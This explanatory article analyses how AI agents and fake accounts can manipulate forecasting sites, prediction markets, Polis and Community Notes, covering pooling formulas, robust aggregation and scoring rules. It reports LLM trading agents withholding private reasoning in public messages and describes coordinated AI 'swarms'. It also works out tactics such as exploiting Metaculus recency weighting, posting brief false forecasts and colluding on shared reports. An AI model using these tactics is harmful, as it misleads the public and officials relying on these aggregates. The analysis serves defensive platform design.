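# Manipulation of forecasting platforms, prediction markets and online deliberation by AI participants

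## The platforms, the participants and what an attacker wants

Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and online deliberation tools collect judgments from many people and combine them into a single probability, price, ranking or short text. Journalists quote these results, investors trade on them, and some public bodies consult them when setting policy. The aggregator is the rule that turns the inputs into the output, for example by taking their median. A participant manipulates such a system by submitting inputs for their effect on the output, whether or not anyone believes those inputs. Some participants are now AI agents, programs built on large language models that can forecast, trade or write without a person directing each step.

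### How an input becomes an output

Metaculus is a forecasting site where users estimate the probability of events, such as the oil price passing a given level by a given date. It publishes a Community Prediction, which is the median of the users' forecasts with recent ones weighted more heavily. The site's help page gives an example. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the published figure is 70%. Cedar joins the next day at 20%, and the figure falls to 60%, the middle of the three forecasts. Bailey later withdraws, and it falls to 50%. After the event happens, the site scores the forecasts over the five days. Alex gains 70 points on the site's baseline scale, and Cedar, whose forecast lowered the published figure while the question was open, loses 68.

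A prediction market produces a probability through trading, so nobody has to state one. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes the standard election contract, which pays $1 if a named candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so observers read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. A trader who thinks 60 cents is too low buys, which pushes the price up, and the new price becomes the market's forecast. Traders use real money on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and play money on Manifold.

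Prediction market prices give more weight to traders who bet more money. Kalshi users who made only one trade before the 2024 election put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while the market favoured Donald Trump. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume.

Prediction markets handle large sums, but the amounts vary widely. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the 2026 US elections at $2.7 billion on the two platforms, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) found that sport drove most of the recent growth. Individual markets can be very small even when the total is large. Crane and Strumpf looked at 24 contracts on House districts in 2024 that together drew less than $250,000, and found that a poll-based model forecast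 better than the prices did.

Deliberation tools collect opinions, and no later event shows which opinion was right, so there is no after-the-fact penalty like the one Cedar suffered. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one such tool, Polis, with a conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. Participants see one another's statements in random order and press agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters. The software groups people who vote alike and displays what each group shares. In one group, 76% of those who voted on a statement favouring higher pay for minimum-wage workers agreed with it. Somebody then has to explain the result to decision-makers. Reading one conversation thoroughly takes dozens of hours of skilled work, which is one reason organisers want language models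 to write the summary.

Community Notes, on the social network X, produces short corrections to posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them, and the aggregator checks for agreement among raters who usually disagree with each other. A note that passes appears under the post for everyone. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to count as Helpful and 5 to count as Not Helpful, so only a few raters can determine whether the whole platform sees it.

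### What an attacker wants

A misreport is a report that differs from what the participant believes and is made to gain something. The gain varies, and so does the defence that would work.

An attacker who wants profit seeks the platform's own rewards and stops when the scheme loses money. Metaculus, for example, offered $50,000 in prizes for its spring 2026 bot tournament. On a market, a trader might push a price to mislead others and then trade against them.

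Other attackers have an outside stake, meaning they benefit from the platform's output itself, apart from any score or trading profit. A campaign might buy its own candidate's contract so that the press reports momentum, accepting a trading loss as the cost of changing what observers believe. An attacker may also try to influence one particular decision. Goldberg and colleagues report that public authorities have built tools like Polis into formal decision-making. A company with a stake in a consultation that uses such a tool therefore needs to sway only the few officials who will read the result.

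The remaining goal is to destroy trust in the platform, which an attacker can achieve even by getting caught. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation confuses people as much as the manipulation would have. A platform that announces every fake account it finds would help such an attacker.

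Outsiders can seldom infer a participant's goal from its behaviour alone. In autumn 2024, Polymarket's prices favoured Trump by more than the polls seemed to justify, and the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was probably the cause. According to Crane and Strumpf, he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the identity and motive of the trader behind the bets became known.

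### Who does the harm

The simplest harmful participant is a single agent that misreports. Misreporting is intentional by definition, but with an AI agent it can be hard to say whose intent it is. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave language models private clues, had them trade in an experimental market and let them post public messages. In 99% of the markets, the agents' public messages were on average much shorter than their private reasoning and left much of it out. Telling the agents to be strategic had no effect on the markets' accuracy, and Galanis found little sign that they could plan ahead. A short message is weak evidence of deceit, but an operator who never asked for dishonesty could still end up running an agent that withholds information.

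An operator is whoever controls an account: a person, an organisation or an AI system. In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many accounts and passes them off as separate participants. Many people run several accounts for ordinary reasons, and Metaculus itself entered dozens of bots in its spring tournament under names that made their origin clear. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that a Polymarket account need not correspond to one person, because one person may use several accounts and several people may share one.

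Honest agents can also cause harm unintentionally if many of them make the same mistake. Metaculus attributes the accuracy of crowds to individual biases that cancel out, provided the whole group isn't biased in the same direction. Agents built on the same few models and given the same news may not meet that condition. Neither identity checks nor searches for dishonest participants would catch them, because each agent has a separate account and reports what it computed.

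Results from Metaculus hint that bots tend to err in the same direction, but they don't isolate this effect. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a pool of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below a team of professional forecasters, while a pool of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. The added bots were weaker forecasters, which explains part of the drop. But if their errors had been random, taking the median should have cancelled out much of the error.

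### How far AI agents already take part

The ten professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had trailed by about 20 points. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer 2026 contest. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten had done so in the previous season.

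Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, although Metaculus does not let them win its prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from August 20, 2026, on which bots held first, fourth and fifth place; de Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots. Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, so their forecasts do not directly affect the public number. However, it can only exclude accounts that it knows to be bots. If a person pastes a model's answers into an ordinary account, Metaculus counts them like anyone else's.

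There is less evidence about AI participants on the markets. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large US trading platform for private investors, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes a test in which language-model agents traded with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. It is unclear how much of the total volume comes from such agents. Crane and Strumpf sort Kalshi's traders by number of trades, not by whether a person or a program placed them. A trader with more than 5,000 trades in the 33 days they studied averaged over 150 a day, which suggests software. However, a single order can fill as several trades, and trading software need not involve a language model.

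Community Notes has gone furthest in letting AI participate. X opened an official channel for AI note writers in September 2025, and Miller and colleagues measured its use over four weeks in June 2026. The most prolific AI writer, built by X's Community Notes team, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status. On 42% of the posts with a Helpful note, no human had proposed a note. Since February 2026, X has also used its Grok model to draft notes, which volunteers refine through ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

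AI writers do not succeed more often than human writers in every comparison. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X, and 13.07% of its notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. A smaller share of its notes was also marked Not Helpful (1.12% against 4.13%). Its notes tended to arrive late and collect fewer ratings, which the aggregator penalises.

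Human raters still decide which notes appear, so submitting many AI notes is not enough to get them published. It can still affect which notes the raters have to choose from, and few operators submit AI notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a review of data up to March 2026, counted 27 enrolled AI accounts. Alexios Mantzarlis, writing in the online publication Indicator in 2026, objected that the languages and topics of the notes now depend on how a handful of hobbyists and researchers set up their AI writers. This would skew the selection of notes even without an attack.

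Nearly all these figures describe AI agents that declared themselves. An undeclared agent that rates notes, votes on Polis or forecasts under a human name is counted as a person.

### What AI changes for a manipulator

Paid humans ran influence operations long before language models could run them. Schroeder and colleagues use the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as their baseline. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human staff cost money, work shifts and can try only a limited number of variations. AI relaxes each of these limits, but by different amounts on different platforms.

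AI lowers the cost per account most where the expense was labour. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one adversary could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and history, though this has not yet been measured. AI does not necessarily make accounts cheaper to open. X asks for a verified email address and phone number behind every AI note writer, and a market position ties up the same money whether a person or a program holds it.

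Varied text helps an attacker because investigators usually find fake accounts by their similarities. Accounts that post the same phrases at the same hours are unlikely to be independent. A language model can give each account its own vocabulary and rhythm, which makes similar wording less useful for detection on any platform where participants write. Forecasts and trades contain little text, so the operator has to vary numbers and timing instead.

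An AI writer's speed depends on what the platform allows. On X, it can work only on posts that the official feeds supply, and a post enters the smaller feeds only after several users have asked for a note. X's own AI writer posted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and some other writer both proposed one. Successful notes from Li and Bakker's AI writer took a median of 7.38 hours to reach Helpful status, compared with 5.90 hours for successful human notes.

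Coordination may be the largest change. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "swarm" for AI agents that pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and adapting to responses. A human team needs meetings and instructions to do this, and both leave traces.

### What a guarantee assumes

Some aggregators come with proofs that they resist manipulation. Each proof depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what share of the participants are fake, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants.

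A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting. With Alex, Bailey and Cedar at 80%, 60% and 20%, the plain median is strategyproof for anyone who only wants the published figure to be close to their own forecast. Cedar would like a lower figure, but entering 1% would leave the median at 60%. If Cedar opens two more accounts and enters 20% in each, the median falls to 20%. The proof of strategyproofness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single participant with a single report. In a small crowd, even one account can be enough. When only Alex and Bailey had forecast, the published figure was the midpoint of their forecasts, so Alex could have raised it from 70% to almost 80% by entering 99%.

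An attacker who can see the other reports can work out how much pressure to apply and where. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, mainly to keep early forecasts from swaying later ones. X gives its more successful AI writers live counts of the ratings on their notes, split into three bins by the raters' usual viewpoint. The official writer uses these counts to delete notes that are likely to fail. A dishonest writer could use them to see which side still needed persuading, so a proof that assumes ratings are secret would not apply to that writer.

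Assumptions about what participants want are the easiest to overlook. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with no outside stake expects its best score from reporting what it believes. If someone had promised Cedar $1,000 for every point the Community Prediction fell, Cedar would still have lost 68 points under the rule, but it might have accepted that loss for the money.

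## Combining forecasts when some are false

The aggregator determines how far a false forecast moves the published figure. Suppose 20 honest people forecast an event, four at each of 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, and an operator then enters 0.99 from five accounts. The usual aggregators all give about 0.20 before the attack and anything from 0.21 to 0.45 after it.

### Four pooling formulas

The mean gives each of the n forecasts a weight of 1/n, so one account among 25 can move it by at most 0.04. The five false reports raise it from 0.20 to 0.36.

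The median is the middle forecast in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. With 25 reports it is the 13th, which here is an honest forecast of 0.21. The operator would have got the same result by entering 0.60, because the median depends on how many reports lie above it, not how far above.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest reports and averages the remaining n − 2k. Dropping five from each end removes all five false reports, along with the five lowest honest ones, and gives 0.21. Dropping two from each end leaves three false reports in the average and gives 0.31.

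The fourth formula works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a forecast of 0.50, −1.39 for 0.20 and 4.60 for 0.99. The aggregator averages these values and converts the result back into a probability:

L = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

pooled forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) explain the appeal of log-odds in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. When forecasters hold independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds, which is the same as adding their log-odds. A very confident forecast therefore counts for more than a hesitant one. This helps if confidence reflects evidence, but anyone can submit a confident number. The five reports of 0.99 raise the log-odds average to 0.45, and five reports of 0.9999 would raise it to 0.68. The mean is 0.36 in both cases.

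| Rule | Breakdown point | One false report at 0.99 | Five at 0.99 | Five at 0.9999 | Accounts at 0.99 needed to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 13 |
| Median | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 20 |
| Trimmed mean, five dropped at each end | (k + 1)/n | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 14 |
| Average of log-odds | 1/n | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 7 |

The breakdown point is the smallest share of false reports that can push the output arbitrarily far, or to the end of its range. The table's values for the mean and trimmed mean apply to quantities with no upper limit, such as a price, where one extreme report can move the mean by any amount. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and their mean reaches 1 only if every report is 1. The strict definition therefore makes the mean look very robust for probabilities, even though every false report shifts it. The last column is a better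 guide in that case.

Log-odds have no upper limit, so a single report can move their average arbitrarily far. A forecast of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds and takes the pooled forecast to 1 whatever everyone else entered. Even with a forecast below 1, one account added to the 20 honest forecasters could move the pooled forecast to 0.50 by claiming odds of just over a trillion to one.

The trimmed mean does well against five false accounts because k happens to match their number. Dropping five forecasts from each end barely helps against a larger attack, because the operator needs 14 accounts to reach 0.50, compared with 13 for the plain mean.

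The median stays within the range of honest forecasts as long as there are fewer false reports than honest ones. In the example, it is 0.22, the highest honest forecast, with 19 false reports. With 20 it jumps to 0.605, midway between 0.22 and 0.99, and with 21 it is 0.99. How well the median limits the effect of false reports depends on how closely the honest forecasters agree. If a fifth of all reports are false and lie at the top, the overall median falls at roughly the 63rd percentile of the honest forecasts. This shifts the median by one percentage point in the example, but the shift could be large on a question where honest forecasts run from 0.05 to 0.80.

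### What clipping and trimming cost

A platform can limit the damage from extreme reports by clipping them, or replacing anything beyond a cap with the cap itself. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site accepts forecasts on yes-or-no questions only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody can enter 0.9999. If the site averaged log-odds, five reports at its upper limit would bring the combined forecast in the example to 0.57. A cap of 0.95 would hold it to 0.37, close to the mean. In this example, clipping barely changes the mean and doesn't change the median.

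A tight cap also limits honest forecasters who have good reason to be sure. Metaculus cites eclipses as events that people can forecast with 99.9% confidence. With a cap of 95%, the platform would publish 95% even if every forecaster correctly said 99.9%.

Trimming has a similar drawback, which is greatest for the median because it trims everything but the middle. If the five forecasts of 0.99 had come from people who had read a document that the other 20 had not seen, the numbers would be the same as in the attack, so any formula that uses only the numbers would give the same output. The median would stay at 0.21 even though the event was almost certain to happen.

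The choice between the mean and the median depends on who the outliers are likely to be. Suppose the event has a 0.99 chance of happening if the five outliers are well informed and a 0.20 chance if they are not. The mean of 0.36 then has a lower expected squared error than the median of 0.21 once the probability that they are well informed exceeds about 11%. Using the median to guard against liars is therefore worthwhile only where liars greatly outnumber insiders among the people who disagree with the crowd.

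There is some evidence that discarding honest forecasts reduces accuracy. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared Metaculus's Community Prediction with forecasts from small groups of the site's top forecasters, and the small groups almost always did worse. Selecting people by their past record is different from dropping extreme forecasts, but the result suggests that larger groups forecast more accurately.

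### Why the median is strategyproof

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules of this kind are strategyproof. He assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that each participant has one favourite output and likes other outputs less the further they lie from it on either side. Under that assumption, nobody can gain by misreporting when the rule takes the median. As in Cedar's case, a more extreme report changes nothing, and a report on the other side of the median can only push the output further from the participant's favourite.

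The mean fails this test. If 24 forecasters average 0.20 and a 25th wants the mean to be 0.30, the 25th does best by reporting 1, which raises the mean only to 0.23.

Moulin also showed that any strategyproof rule that treats participants alike and uses only their favourite outputs takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 numbers fixed beforehand. Placing half of these fixed numbers at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median when n is odd. A platform could instead place some of them at a historical base rate. It would then take more accounts to pull the output away from the base rate, whether they belonged to an attacker or to honest forecasters with real news.

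None of this stops the attack in the example, because the theorem concerns the output that participants want, which may differ from what they believe. An operator with an outside stake in a high figure wants an output near 1. When it enters 0.99, it is reporting that preference truthfully, which is all the theorem guarantees. A bloc of five real people who all hope for the same headline can also shift the result. They gain nothing by exaggerating further, since they are already above the median, but their five entries still raise it.

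No choice of fixed numbers stops an operator from opening extra accounts, as Cedar did. Moulin's assumption also excludes an attacker who wants to discredit the platform and would be equally happy with an absurdly high or absurdly low figure.

### Robust aggregation as a game

A strategyproof rule can still be inaccurate. Even when forecasters are honest, the best way to combine their reports depends on how their evidence overlaps, which the aggregator usually doesn't know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with medical tests. If one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, a doctor who treats the two as independent will become too confident.

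*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) models forecast aggregation as a game. The aggregator commits to a formula. Nature, which represents the worst case, then picks an information structure, which consists of the prior probability of the event and the joint distribution of the event and the experts' evidence. Each expert honestly reports the probability that follows from their own evidence.

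Regret is the formula's expected squared error minus that of an omniscient forecaster, who knows the information structure and sees everyone's evidence. A formula's score in the game is its regret under the information structure where that regret is highest. Always answering 0.5 guarantees a regret of at most 1/4, so a formula that can't score below 1/4 is no better in the worst case than ignoring the forecasts.

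If the experts' information can relate to the event in any way, no formula can guarantee better results than always forecasting 0.5. Arieli and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to two fair coin flips. Each expert sees one coin, and the event happens if the coins differ. One coin alone gives no information about the event, so both experts always report 0.5 and the aggregator learns nothing from them. The omniscient forecaster sees both coins and is always right.

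With only two experts, a formula for combining forecasts can guarantee much lower regret if we assume that their evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. The simple mean can still have a regret of 0.0625, for instance when one expert knows nothing and reports 0.5 while the other knows the answer. A better formula treats the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior and then applies Bayes' rule. Its regret is at most 0.0260, and no formula can guarantee a regret below 0.0225.

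*Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) nearly closed that gap with a program that ran for many rounds. In each round, the program gave more weight to the information structures on which the current formula did badly, then found the formula that did best on the new mixture. The resulting formula had a regret of 0.0226.

They also give an example in which simple averaging produces too low a probability. The prior probability of rain is 30%, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 50%. Each has found a reason to expect rain, and together the two reasons justify 70%, but the average is 50%. For a similar reason, their computed formula combines two confident forecasts into a more extreme one, so two forecasts of 0.9 yield a probability above 0.9.

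A formula tuned for honest, independent experts is risky on an open platform because it treats agreement between forecasters as extra evidence. If one operator controls two accounts that agree, the formula counts a single claim as if two independent experts had made it.

Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the aggregator knows less. In the earlier model, the experts' combined evidence could in principle settle whether the event would happen. In the 2026 model, the hidden state determines only the event's probability, as when one weather pattern makes rain 20% likely and another makes it 80% likely. The aggregator knows neither the two possible probabilities nor how common each state is. The proposed formula multiplies each of the two experts' log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results. Its worst-case regret, found by numerical search, is 0.0255, and no formula can get below 0.0234. Rules designed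 for the earlier model do worse, with regrets between 0.0298 and 0.0625.

Multiplying the sum of the two log-odds by 0.5 would give their average, so multiplying by 0.585 makes the combined forecast slightly more extreme when the reports agree. Two forecasts of 0.90 become 0.93, so an operator with two accounts would get a higher number than it entered in either. Chen and colleagues assume two honest experts, so their result offers no protection against this. Without the independence assumption, the best possible regret goes back to 1/4, even if the aggregator knows how often each expert gives each forecast.

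Adding more experts doesn't eliminate worst-case regret either. Arieli and colleagues show that when the experts' evidence is independent and equally good, the lowest regret an aggregator can guarantee approaches 1/4 as the number of experts grows. This happens because the aggregator doesn't know the prior. If it did, it could combine the reports perfectly.

### Adding adversarial experts

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) adds adversaries to this game. They make up k of the n experts, a share written γ = k/n. The adversaries know the true outcome, see every honest report and coordinate with each other. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their errors can be correlated in any way. Each expert reports either High or Low, and the aggregator sees only x, the number of High reports. Regret measures how much worse the aggregator does than an omniscient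 forecaster who sees only the honest reports.

For absolute loss, the distance between the output and the outcome, the optimal rule is the trimmed mean with k reports dropped at each end:

f(x) = 0 if x ≤ k

f(x) = (x − k) / (n − 2k) if k < x < n − k

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ n − k

If four of 20 honest experts and all five adversaries say High, then x is 9, the plain average is 0.36 and the trimmed mean is 4/15, or about 0.27.

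The worst-case regret simplifies to e × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ), where e is the chance that a single honest expert's signal is wrong and γ is the share of experts who are adversaries. If the event has a 50% chance of happening and each honest expert is right 80% of the time, regret is 0.20 with no adversaries and 0.27 when they make up a fifth of the experts. The formula does not depend on the number of experts, so five adversaries among 25 do as much harm as 500 among 2,500. Growth therefore does not make a platform safer if the number of fake accounts grows at the same rate.

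In the worst case behind this number, the honest experts' errors are so correlated that either 5 or all 20 of them say High when the event will happen, and either none or 15 do when it won't. Anyone who saw only the honest reports would know whether the event will happen. But the five adversaries all say Low when it will and High when it won't, so the aggregator sees a total of 5 or 20 Highs either way and has to guess.

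The trimmed mean is optimal only up to a certain share of adversaries. This limit is 37.5% in the example where honest experts are right 80% of the time, and about 17% if they are right only 60% of the time. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore every forecast and give a constant answer. A platform is therefore much easier to capture when its honest forecasters are less accurate, even if there are many of them.

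A platform has to know k to use the rule, and Guo and Kong find that regret grows roughly in line with the error in its estimate of k. In the example with five adversaries among 25, worst-case regret is 0.36 if no reports are dropped, 0.27 if five are dropped at each end, and 0.33 if eight are dropped at each end. Dropping 12 at each end leaves only the median, and regret rises to 0.50, no better than a fixed guess. The median does this badly only when honest experts' errors are heavily correlated. Suppose that 12 of the 20 honest experts say High half the time, and all 20 do the other half. Five adversaries saying Low can then overturn the majority whenever only 12 honest experts say High.

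Squared loss penalizes confident mistakes more, so the optimal rule is more cautious. Its forecast is again flat up to k High reports, rises in a straight line and is flat from n − k onwards, but it no longer reaches 0 or 1. With the same 80% accuracy and five adversaries among 25, it starts at 0.27 and ends at 0.73. The guarantee holds up to an adversary share of about 44% here. The platform must know both the prior and the experts' accuracy to compute the rule. The optimal forecast is the prior if the platform knows only the prior, and 0.5 if it knows neither.

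Guo and Kong also tested the rules in a less contrived setting than the worst case. They trained 100 image classifiers on different samples of one dataset, asked them whether each picture showed a given kind of object, and added adversarial voters. The squared-loss rule did best against adversaries who always opposed the honest majority. A plain majority vote came close, while averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. But averaging did better than the squared-loss rule when there were only a few adversaries and they voted at random. The classifiers were accurate enough that the honest majority was rarely in doubt, which probably explains why majority voting did so well.

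Guo and Kong show that when experts report probabilities, as they do on forecasting sites, a single adversary can make every aggregation rule uninformative on a yes-or-no question. Suppose one honest expert knows the outcome and reports 0 or 1, while the other honest experts know nothing and report 0.5. The adversary reports the opposite of the informed expert. Whatever the outcome, the reports are then one 0, one 1 and the rest 0.5, so they give the aggregator no information and its regret is 1/4. This holds for any number of experts, even if their evidence is independent. With more than two possible outcomes, the number of adversaries needed is one less than the number of outcomes.

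Guo and Kong connect the rare case of a lone, certain expert in a crowd that knows nothing to ordinary questions by measuring how far k honest reports could shift the ideal forecast. The unavoidable regret is at most the square of that distance and, provided no possible set of reports is too rare, at least a fixed fraction of that square. A few impostors can therefore do comparable damage where a few honest people could legitimately change the answer. The example of five forecasters at 0.99 showed the same tension, which limits what any formula can do without outside information, such as payment for accuracy or a track record.

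### What Metaculus does

Metaculus uses a recency-weighted median, which is resistant to extreme numbers. Until November 2024 it also published the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that took forecasters' track records into account. When a question's options are listed as separate subquestions, the site calculates each median separately and does not make them add up to 100%. An operator can therefore raise one candidate's figure without lowering anyone else's, although a total well above 100% might reveal the attack.

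The site excludes declared bots by default, which protects the public forecast from the most obvious source of correlated or mass-produced forecasts. Excluding them may also make the public forecast less accurate, since *AI forecasting in 2026* describes bots as competitive with active human forecasters.

Recency weighting makes a median easier to manipulate. Older forecasts may predate important news, so it makes sense to count them less, but this gives the most recent forecasts the most influence. In an earlier description of the Metaculus formula, each person's current forecast counts once, and the nth forecast, from oldest to newest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. If the site still uses these weights, five false forecasts that arrive after the 20 honest ones in the example hold 48% of the total weight. A sixth raises their share to 54% and moves the published figure to 0.99, whereas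 an unweighted median would require 20 or 21 false accounts. The share of forecasts needed falls as the crowd grows. Among 200 forecasts, the newest 18 hold half the weight.

Honest forecasters can undo this quickly if they notice. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* describes a button that the site introduced to keep its aggregates up to date, which re-enters an unchanged forecast as a new one. In the example, one honest forecaster pressing it after the attack would cut the false accounts' share to 49% and bring the median back to the honest range. However, the operator of the false accounts can also use the button, and can have software press it at any hour.

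An attacker can also lose fewer points by keeping a false forecast up only briefly, because Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open. A forecast of 99.9% on an event that doesn't happen scores −897 on the baseline scale if it stands throughout. If an account enters that forecast for one hour of a 30-day question, perhaps while a journalist is checking the figure, and then withdraws it, it loses about 1.2 points.

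## Scoring rules and the incentive to misreport

An aggregator can limit how far a false forecast moves the published figure, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to be honest. Platforms use scores to provide one. A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a number, which the platform pays out as money or adds to the forecaster's points.

### Why honest reports earn the most

Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. Under a scoring rule S(r, x), the forecaster's expected score is

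p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950. His quadratic rule is S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)². Its expected score is 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², which multiplies out to 1 − p + 2pr − r². The same expression can be written as

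1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it worsens the forecaster's expected score unless r = p, so the rule is strictly proper. The expected loss from a misreport is the square of the difference between r and p. Someone who believes 20% and reports 30% loses 0.01 on average.

The proof assumes that a point is worth the same to the forecaster in either outcome. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that delay can break this assumption. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within five years. If a yes would pay out after one year and a no after five, a forecaster who believes 50% and discounts future money at 10% a year does best by reporting 59%, because the payment for a yes is worth more today. A platform can avoid this by paying everyone on a fixed date.

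### Forecasters with an outside stake

Suppose a platform pays a × S dollars and publishes a weighted average in which one forecaster's report has weight w. That forecaster also gains v dollars for each unit by which the published probability moves in the desired direction. Shading the report by d costs a·d² on average and brings in v·w·d. The difference is greatest at

d = v·w / (2a)

For a small d, the cost is tiny compared with the gain, so even a slight outside stake makes some misreporting worthwhile.

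Cedar was promised $1,000 for every point the forecast falls, so v is $100,000. If Cedar is one of 25 forecasters in a plain mean, w is 0.04. With a payment of $100 for a perfect forecast, the formula gives d = 20, far more than the scale allows, so Cedar should enter 0%. Moving from an honest 20% to 0% costs Cedar $4 in expected payment and earns it $800.

To keep Cedar's misreport down to one percentage point, the platform would have to pay $200,000 for a perfect forecast. Offering that to all 25 forecasters could cost $5 million on a single question. Recruiting more forecasters lowers each one's weight, so each payment can be smaller, but the maximum total stays at v/(2d) if the same share of them have such a stake. The platform could recover most of the money through an entry fee, but forecasters would then have to risk large losses. Rewards therefore have to grow with the value of whatever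 depends on the forecast, and a leaderboard or a modest prize can't deter someone with a lot at stake from misreporting.

Giving a forecaster more weight increases both the size of their best misreport and the effect of a misreport of any given size. Their best misreport moves the output by v·w²/(2a), so doubling someone's weight for a good track record quadruples the distortion they would choose to cause. The formula doesn't apply to a median, where most reports have no effect and a few can have a large one.

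If a platform knows how much a forecaster stands to gain from a decision based on the forecast, it can deduct that amount from the forecaster's payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 50%, the forecaster believes the probability is 40%, and the rental is worth $30 to the forecaster. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to $100, reporting 51% lowers the forecaster's expected payment by $1.21, far less than the $30 gain. If the mayor deducts $30 from the payment whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster gains only the ordinary score and has no reason to misreport.

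If the mayor misjudges the value of the favour by $4, the forecaster can still gain up to $4 by misreporting a probability across the threshold. This is worthwhile only if the forecaster's belief is within 20 percentage points of the threshold. Quadrupling the payment scale to $400 reduces that distance to 10 points. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind on the size of the misreport and the harm to the decision. He also shows that penalties for misreporting need to be heavy only near the thresholds where the decision changes.

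A public platform rarely knows what its anonymous participants stand to gain. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, found that when everyone knows a trader has an incentive outside the market, the price can in many cases still reflect all the traders' information, because that trader can make a costly move to win the others' trust. If the others are unsure whether the incentive exists, and it would be large, the trader cannot win their trust this way.

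### Forecasters who coordinate their reports

Forecasters who care only about their scores can still gain from misreporting together. Suppose one believes 0.4 and another 0.8. Their honest reports earn a combined quadratic score of 1.60 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. If both report 0.6, the combined score is 1.68 or 1.28. They gain 0.08 whatever happens, and can divide it so that both are better off.

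Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events, a group whose members disagree can all submit a particular shared report and earn more in total than honest reporting would, by the same amount in either outcome. This report can be found by plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against their belief. The curve bends upwards, and the shared report lies where its slope equals the average of the slopes at the members' beliefs.

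The shared report is the mean of the forecasters' probabilities under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the shared report comes from averaging their log-odds. The gain from sharing a report grows quickly with disagreement. With quadratic scores, a pair who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as a pair who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

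The members don't need to know about the scheme. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts and submits a shared report on their behalf. It could pay each person what their own forecast would have earned and keep the surplus. An operator whose AI agents arrive at different forecasts could do the same without persuading anyone.

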